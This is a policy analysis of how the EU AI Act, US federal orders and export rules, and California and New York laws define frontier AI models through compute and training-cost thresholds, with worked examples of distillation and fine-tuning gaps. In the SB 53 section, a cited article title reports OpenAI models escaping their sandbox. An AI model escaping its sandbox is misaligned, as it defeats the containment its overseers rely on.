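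The provider could argue that a model leaves the class as soon as it no longer has high-impact capabilities, because Article 51(1) is in the present tense. The definition supports this argument. But the guidelines describe no procedure for removing a model on this ground, and under them providers should keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The Commission could help by raising the threshold, which would remove the presumption for older models, although it would still have to clarify what happens to models already in the class.

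The moving definition works better for a new model trained today with 2 × 10^25 FLOP by a company that is catching up. The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, although the largest known run used 25 times as much compute. The provider can then show that its model is well behind the frontier. The guidelines also allow the Commission to consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a narrow excess should help. But the provider has to prepare the evidence and carry out its duties in the meantime, and the Commission has to write a reasoned decision for each case. The Act reserves this procedure for exceptional cases, but if dozens of models cross 10^25 FLOP and most are well behind the frontier, most of the models above the threshold will be exceptions.

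Capable models can also stay below the threshold. Under Article 51(1), a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP belongs to the class if it is as capable as the most advanced models. But until the Commission adds other criteria, the guidelines require providers to notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the class. The Commission would have to learn of a capable model below the threshold some other way, such as through an alert from the scientific panel, and then designate it. Designation will matter more as training methods improve.

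A moving definition also has a drawback. A model that can help someone break into computer networks is just as useful for that purpose after a better model appears, but under Article 3(64) it may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission mentions the possible justification that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. Where it hasn't adapted, the Commission could still designate an old model because of its impact, for instance if very many people use it. Designating the model for its capabilities alone would be harder, since Article 51 requires these to be equivalent to a standard that keeps rising.

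### How the Commission counts compute

The July 2025 guidelines also use a fixed number to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act places lighter duties on providers of all such models, mainly to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't specify how general a model must be to count. The European Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

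The Commission arrived at 10^23 FLOP by looking at eight models, most with one to four billion parameters. Their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several smaller models in its original sample, trained for research by universities and non-profit groups, were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

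The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that transcribes speech remains outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one thing. A model below 10^23 can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Since the figure appears only in guidelines, the Commission can change it without a delegated act.

For the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

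| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Yes, including samples that the provider discards |
| Training models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
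| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research and failed experiments | No |

This total is harder to calculate than pre-training compute alone. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, and the top of that range is above the threshold.

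The largest gap in the count is probably distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training data. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, takes another 6 × 10^24. The small model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though training the large model took twelve times the threshold.

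A model's training compute can also keep rising after release. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training is part of the same model's lifecycle. If a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its provider later adds 3 × 10^24 of post-training, the model crosses the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission. An open-weight model with a free and open-source licence would also lose its exemption from some documentation duties, because the Act doesn't extend that exemption to models with systemic risk.

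Other companies often modify a model too, and the Commission did not want every small change to create new duties. Under the guidelines, another company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is relative to the original model, not to the frontier. The Commission's stated reason is that processing the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

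If the modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. For example, if the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider. A company that can't know or estimate the figure because the original developer kept it secret reaches its limit at about 3.3 × 10^24, a fifth as much.

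The rule of a third also leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount, so it isn't normally the model's provider. The first company counts only the work it did itself or had others do on its behalf. Unless the Commission makes an exception, neither company has to notify the Commission.

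### Notifications, enforcement and the unchanged threshold

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies with a systemic-risk model already trained or in training, but not yet on the EU market, to notify it within two weeks of that date. There appears to be no public record of which providers did so, or of any provider attempting a rebuttal. As adopted in 2024, Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Without such a list or a published decision, outsiders can't tell how far behind the frontier a model must be for a rebuttal to succeed.

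The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases a request to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission's known inquiries so far have concerned safety incidents more than thresholds. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents. He also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures.

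In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts. In one of them, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and adjusting it through regular reviews. They favour following the frontier because better algorithms make it increasingly hard to track a fixed level of capability with a compute threshold. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

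This advice implies a higher threshold. In the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model, a threshold between 5 and 22 percent of the largest training run would cover 10 to 20 new models a year. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end is more than twice the current threshold.

Another of the six studies, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), proposes measuring capabilities directly. It combines a model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a single figure, weighting each test by how models' scores vary together. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its figure exceeded a threshold based on a reference model that the regulator chose. The class would move as Article 3(64) implies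 if the regulator chose a new reference model whenever the frontier advanced, but keeping the same one for years would fix the threshold again, in test scores instead of FLOP. The regulator would also have to replace the tests, since benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models once they all score close to the maximum.

The Commission has shown more interest in reviewing the compute threshold than in developing an alternative. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether they would have to wait until 2027. By April, Bertuzzi reported, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing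 so.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU could have used this ordinary legislation to change the threshold, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the text as of 27 July and marks the new amendments, shows none in that article. The threshold is still 10^25. The Commission still has the power to change it, but there is no sign that it has done so since.

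The amendments give more work to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group develop both. Before, this applied only when a single provider developed both. The preamble to the amending regulation calls on the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff for its tasks. Because the threshold is still 10^25, those tasks include handling a growing number of notifications and, if providers contest them, deciding separately on each model that is no longer near the frontier.

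## The US federal 10^26 FLOP line and the export rule that tied it to open models

The US federal threshold was ten times the EU's and began as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers report on models that could threaten national security. Section 4.2(b) (Federal Register, 2023) required the department to define which models this covered and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

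Developers had to tell the government about training runs they were planning or carrying out, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how those weights were protected, and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission to train or release anything. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of its rated speed, such a cluster could train a model at the 10^26 reporting threshold in about 29 days.

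### Why 10^26?

The order gives no reason for the figure. When Biden signed it, no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that. At first, the duty could therefore only affect models that developers were still training or planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3 passed the threshold the following month.

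The government first explained the number in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department used 10^26 again in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which runs American export controls, gave two reasons. First, it said that controlling models below 10^26 would achieve nothing because they were already stored on computers around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Second, it said that technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, which it equated with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. The bureau cited no test that singled out 10^26.

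These reasons came more than 14 months after the executive order and concerned exports, so they are only indirect evidence of what the White House had in mind. Officials most likely wanted to cover the next generation of models without burdening existing ones, and chose 10^26 because it was the first power of ten above the training compute of every model on the market. If so, the threshold was based on where the frontier stood in 2023 rather than on a measured level of danger.

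### A licence to export model weights

The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. It was the first to restrict exports of weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Someone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly, run the model without its developer and remove its safeguards more easily. The rule required a company to get a licence before sending the weights of a closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) to any other country if training had taken 10^26 operations or more.

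The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse a licence to export weights, except to 18 close allies and partners. Companies headquartered in those countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on American-controlled chips. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet, since the weights stayed with the developer.

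The export rule counted compute more strictly than the EU's guidelines do. Both include fine-tuning, but the export rule also covered distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. In the earlier example, a small model was trained partly on the output of a private model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU's guidelines count only 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model. If the private model generated more than 10 percent of the training data, the export rule counted about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above its threshold.

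### A threshold tied to what anyone can download

The rule did not control open-weight models at all, however much compute they had taken. It also exempted some closed models above 10^26, and this second exemption made the threshold move. Note 2 to the new entry on the export control list exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks would decide what counted as a match. So the effective threshold was

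threshold for closed models = the larger of 10^26 and *N*,

where *N* is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model. This is a relative threshold in federal regulation. It followed the best model that anyone could download, whereas the EU's definition of systemic risk follows the most advanced models of all.

When the rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed figure applied. If a developer then releases an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold does not automatically rise to that number, because *N* depends on how efficiently someone else could train an equally capable model.

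| How the open model's developer trained it | Operations needed to match it (*N*) | Closed models that leave control |
|---|---|---|
| With better methods than anyone has published | 6 × 10^26 | From 10^26 to just under 6 × 10^26 |
| With the best published methods | 3 × 10^26 | From 10^26 to just under 3 × 10^26 |
| With half the efficiency of the best published methods | 1.5 × 10^26 | From 10^26 to just under 1.5 × 10^26 |
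| With a fifth of that efficiency | 6 × 10^25 | None |

If the new open model's developer used the best published methods, a closed model like Claude Opus 4, which took perhaps 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, would no longer need a licence. A closed model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would still need one. The last row is quite realistic, since in 2026 Magic matched the base model of a leading open-weight model with about a fiftieth of the compute. If published methods were that much better than those used for the new open model, *N* would be only 6 × 10^24, and releasing the model would not exempt any closed models.

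According to the preamble, closed models are exempt from control if they are less powerful than the best open-weight model, but the rule itself compares the number of training operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and excellent secret methods might be much more capable than the open model and still be exempt, while a poorly trained closed model at 4 × 10^26 FLOP would need a licence even if it were less capable. The bureau knew that developers of closed models had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

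Note 2 adds that *N* should not decrease when training methods improve. Without this provision, a company could export a model legally and then need a licence for the same model a year later because someone had published a better method. But as methods improve, the provision also leaves more capable models outside the export control. If *N* stays at 3 × 10^26 and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third within a year, a new closed model just below the threshold will be about as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier.

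The rule also let companies fine-tune open-weight models without making them subject to export controls, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. That limit was either a fixed number of operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the rule itself gives 2.5 × 10^25. If the quoted phrase means *N*, the limit would rise with the threshold, to 7.5 × 10^25 in the second row of the table.

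### Who decides that a model has left control?

An exporter could ask the bureau to classify its model to find out whether it was exempt. It could also classify the model itself, relying on guidance from the bureau or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

Note 2 refers to technical opinions only if the agencies have published them, and it sets no deadline for publishing them, names no benchmarks, and gives no method for calculating *N*. In the example, a company with a closed model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP might be entitled to export it as soon as the open model appeared, but it would take a legal risk until an agency confirmed the new threshold. The agencies would have had to estimate how much compute an efficient developer would need for a model that perhaps nobody had trained that way. That is harder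 than estimating the compute used to train an existing model, which outsiders often get wrong by a factor of 2 or 3.

### The case for following open models

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the exemption because thieves and hostile governments have no reason to steal or smuggle a model when they can download a better one. Requiring a licence for the weaker model would therefore reduce developers' sales without protecting anything. The bureau also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective.

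This argument depends on leaving open-weight models uncontrolled, a choice the bureau defended separately. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies build products on them and independent researchers use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. It promised to keep watching the risks. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, had already used open-weight models as a reference point for audits. It recommended auditing certain closed models, especially those more capable than the advanced open ones, because today's closed models are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later.

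A threshold of this kind would also keep the number of controlled models steady if open-weight models stayed a constant distance behind the frontier. If *N* is always a quarter of the compute of the largest training run, a gap of about one year's growth, the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model gives about nine new models above the threshold each year, compared with 38 in 2028 for a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP.

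For chips, the bureau used a different kind of moving limit, a schedule set in advance. Data-centre companies from outside the group of close allies could apply for approval to install a set amount of computing power in each country. The limit was equivalent to about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and would rise to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau aimed to keep these companies about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. But 40,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed can execute 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a cluster that the bureau considered about a year behind the frontier could already train a model at the fixed threshold. Companies can plan around a schedule more easily than around *N* because they know the future limits, but those limits will be wrong if the forecast behind them is wrong.

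### What could go wrong

Note 2 sets no limit on who may publish the reference model. If a Chinese company released the open-weight model in the example, American companies could export closed models that had needed a licence the day before, at a time no American official had chosen. The bureau would answer that the licence requirement no longer served a purpose, because China already had a better model. That is a good answer if the open model really is better for the uses that worry the government.

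An aggregate of common benchmarks can't establish that. A developer can train a model to do well on those benchmarks, and a high enough score would raise the threshold even if the model were mediocre at everything else. Specialised models are a more serious problem. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on biological data could be far better at designing pathogens than any open-weight model, yet it would no longer be controlled once a general-purpose chatbot had raised *N* to 3 × 10^26. The executive order had a much lower threshold for biological models, but the export rule had no equivalent.

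The exemption also depends on how useful a control is rather than how dangerous the models are. If open-weight models caught up with closed ones, most closed models would become exempt just as the dangerous capabilities became available to everyone. This makes sense for an export rule, since a licence can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It would make much less sense for a law that requires safety tests or incident reports, because a company's model can still cause accidents when an equally capable one is freely available.

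### Two days before companies had to comply

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. It did not mention the 10^26 threshold or the exemptions tied to open-weight models, so the decision is not evidence that officials found fault with either.

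The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, despite the announcement, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule on chips and data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026. The relative threshold was law for 22 months, but the government never enforced it. By then several states had copied the fixed figure of 10^26 into their own laws, and Congress was debating it again.

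## California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act: the $100 million training-cost test

Two state legislatures added a minimum training cost to the federal threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* reports that New York's legislators learned from the bill's failure. They passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two conditions, then removed the cost condition in March 2026.

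Unlike a plain compute threshold, a training-cost threshold moves without an amendment. As better hardware makes computing cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so it takes more compute to reach the threshold.

### The two conditions in SB 1047

Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. To find out whether these duties applied, a developer would have made a reasonable assessment of its training run's cost, using the average market price of cloud computing (chips rented in someone else's data centre) when training started. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

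Because a model had to meet both conditions,

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and *F*,

where *F* is the number of operations that $100 million buys. The federal export rule later used the same form for closed models, with open-weight models in place of prices.

From January 2027, a state agency could have changed the 10^26 compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained why in its June analysis of the bill. The agency could adjust the compute figure if better methods made a 10^25 model dangerous, or if 10^26 models proved harmless while far larger ones existed. But if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, only the legislature could respond. The committee presented this limit as a reassurance. In response to opposition from trade groups such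 as the California Chamber of Commerce, it said the bill would not impose exorbitant costs on startups because it applied only above a dollar amount that no agency could change.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to stay responsible. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it up to those limits. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

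The legislature added the $10 million condition after that analysis, and it seems to have created a gap that the drafters probably did not intend. Read literally, the final text made the original developer responsible for a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards would have been neither a covered model nor a "covered model derivative".

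### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept both figures but counted only the cost of the final training run, at average published prices for cloud computing in the United States. It had no adjustment for inflation. It also covered any model distilled from one that met both conditions, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

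The duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one covered model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A company that had itself trained a $100 million model already met the second condition, so the total mattered only for companies that distilled other companies' models. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that legislators wrote the distillation clause with companies like DeepSeek in mind. But a company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would not have become a large developer until it trained its seventeenth.

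The clause would have worked better on large companies' small models. At late-2026 prices, the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used for the small model in the earlier distillation example would cost about $22 million, so the RAISE Act would have covered that model if its capabilities were similar to the large model's.

### How many operations $100 million buys

The calculation needs a chip's rated speed, the share of that speed it reaches in training, and its rental price:

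FLOP per dollar = rated speed × share reached × 3,600 seconds / price per hour.

An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its rated 990 trillion operations per second executes about 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November. At that price, a dollar buys about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and $100 million buys about 3.6 × 10^25.

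That is little more than a third of 10^26. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $275 million at this price, so any model that met the compute condition would also meet the dollar condition. On H100s, the dollar condition begins to exclude models only when the price falls below $1.43 an hour. It would also have excluded no models trained on H100s when California's legislature voted. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 rental price at $4.44 an hour in the third quarter of 2024, which makes the cost of 10^26 FLOP about $310 million.

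So the dollar condition initially mattered only because it limited how far the compute threshold could later fall. If California's agency had lowered its figure to 10^25 operations in 2027, the effective threshold would still have been about 3.6 × 10^25, because training with less compute would have cost under $100 million. Models below that level would have been exempt however dangerous they had become.

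The price of computing determines how soon the condition would start to exclude models above 10^26. Epoch AI calculates from inflation-adjusted purchase prices that chip performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the gain is 45 percent. The adjusted rate suits SB 1047, whose dollar amount rose with inflation, and the unadjusted rate suits the RAISE Act. At 49 percent a year, *F* reaches 10^26 after about two and a half years, in mid-2029. The 90 percent interval corresponds to dates between late 2028 and early 2030.

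This assumes that rents follow purchase prices, as they roughly did over the past few years. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so the number of operations a dollar bought grew by about 43 percent a year. But progress comes in bursts. Epoch AI found growth of only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then almost a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips came to dominate the market.

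### Why the dollar line still falls behind

The largest training runs grow much faster than *F*. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets for the rest. A training-cost threshold adjusts for the cheaper computing but not for the larger budgets.

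The table starts with the H100 price above and the largest known training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumes that training runs grow fivefold a year.

| November | FLOP that $100 million buys | Effective threshold | Largest training run | Largest run as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 2027 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 25 |
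| 2028 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 125 |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^28 | about 520 |
| 2030 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^29 | about 1,700 |

Once the dollar condition determines the threshold, training runs at the frontier that grow fivefold a year will increase tenfold relative to it every 23 months, compared with every 17 months for a fixed threshold. Fivefold growth may well be too fast for the later years, since the supply of chips is growing more slowly. But even if the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would outpace a threshold that rises 1.49-fold a year. The dollar threshold would keep up only if developers stopped increasing their budgets, as they do in Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

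The effect on the number of covered models is small. In the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model, a threshold of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would exclude about four of the more than 50 new models a year that exceed 10^26 FLOP. To keep the threshold at a constant distance from the frontier, a legislature would have to raise the dollar amount 3.5-fold every year, from $100 million to more than $4 billion in three years.

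A dollar threshold moves in the wrong direction for a legislature that is more worried about dangerous capabilities than about the number of models. Cheaper chips put a given model within reach of more developers, and they also raise the amount of compute a developer can use before reaching the threshold. If each year hardware improves 1.49-fold and better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold, a capability that costs $275 million to train today will cost less than $100 million in about eight months.

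### Whose price, and for which run?

Companies that own their chips pay much less for computing than those that rent. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a rough estimate of $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of use for the owner of an Nvidia GB300, while Sarı's median for renting the similar B300 on demand is $9.32. Both bills applied the market price to everyone, so two companies that did the same training on the same chips would have had the same training cost under either bill. An owner could therefore have crossed the $100 million line after spending about $30 million.

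The harder problem is choosing the market price. Sarı found H200 chips offered at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. The median price of an H100 was $3.26 with a reservation and $3.92 without one. Neither bill explained how to average such prices, or whether to use the price of the developer's own type of chip. The amount of computation $100 million buys also depends on the number format, because a chip can execute roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Both bills counted operations without regard to precision, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit numbers could get about 7 × 10^25 FLOP for $100 million instead of 3.6 × 10^25.

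The test doesn't use companies' confidential accounts, so an outsider who knew the training compute, the chips used and the date training began could estimate the cost, as the law defines it, from published prices. But outsiders' estimates of training compute are already unreliable, and the dollar test would have added uncertainty about prices.

A chip shortage reduces the amount of compute needed to reach the $100 million threshold, and in 2026 it did so quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. If a B200 does 2.25 times as much work in an hour as an H100, which is close to the ratio of their rated speeds, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $86 million at the March price and $185 million six weeks later. SB 1047 would have covered the second run but not the first, even if the two models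 were identical.

The 10^26 condition means a shortage can lower the effective threshold to 10^26 but no further. Both bills used the price at the start of training, so later price changes would not have affected models already in training. A severe shortage can also leave no current on-demand price to average. SemiAnalysis, for example, lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

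It was also unclear which computing counted towards the cost. SB 1047 referred only to the computing power used to train the model. An earlier New York Senate version of the RAISE Act included all computing used in training, but the legislature narrowed this to the "final training run" without defining the term. Suppose prices have fallen enough for the dollar condition to matter, and a company spends $80 million on pre-training and $40 million on reinforcement learning (post-training in which the model learns from scores for its answers). The company exceeds $100 million only if these count as one run. Such cases would become common as post-training grows.

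### Why New York dropped the test

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, which had become law that autumn. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back some of their provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but not the cost test. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act was to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so the $100 million test was apparently law for about a week.

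The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations alone and expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the dollar test and the distillation clause were removed. The heaviest duties now depend on whether the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

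Hochul seems never to have given a reason for removing the dollar test in particular. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by aligning the bill with California's SB 53. The test most likely disappeared because SB 53 didn't contain it, not because anyone had found that it worked badly.

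Its best-known critic was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* argues that cost and compute thresholds identify startups poorly and that revenue may be a better guide. The firm invests in such startups, and it helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly. Still, it has a point if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford lawyers and auditors. A startup can raise $100 million, spend nearly all of it on one training run, and have little left for compliance.

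Supporters of the cost test wanted to cover that company because its model is as dangerous as one from a profitable developer. Route Fifty notes that many AI developers attract millions or billions in investment while earning little or no revenue, and that Chinese developers also generally have lower revenues. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's draft, which also omitted the distillation clause, "let China off the hook".

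MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. The price calculation supports this for large models. At November 2026 rents for H100s, removing the dollar condition brings no additional models under the law, since all those above 10^26 FLOP cost well over $100 million. Removing the distillation clause matters more, because its $5 million minimum corresponds to about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the same rents, so the clause could reach models with less than a fiftieth of the compute that the law now requires. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to reach high capability without a large training run. It recommends that Congress have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities and update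 it regularly. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a compute threshold that no longer changes with prices.

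## California's SB 53: a fixed line with a yearly review

New York took the definitions in its amended law from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 still kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it replaced the training-cost condition with one based on the developer's revenue and requires a state agency to review the definitions every year.

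### A test for the model and a test for the company

The California Department of Technology, which carries out the review, lists three definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its release, as it can in the EU. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

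A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if the compute it uses, or intends to use, meets the threshold by itself. Two companies can therefore take a model past the threshold together without either reaching it alone, as under the EU's guidelines. The definition also doesn't mention distillation, so the compute used to train the larger model apparently doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

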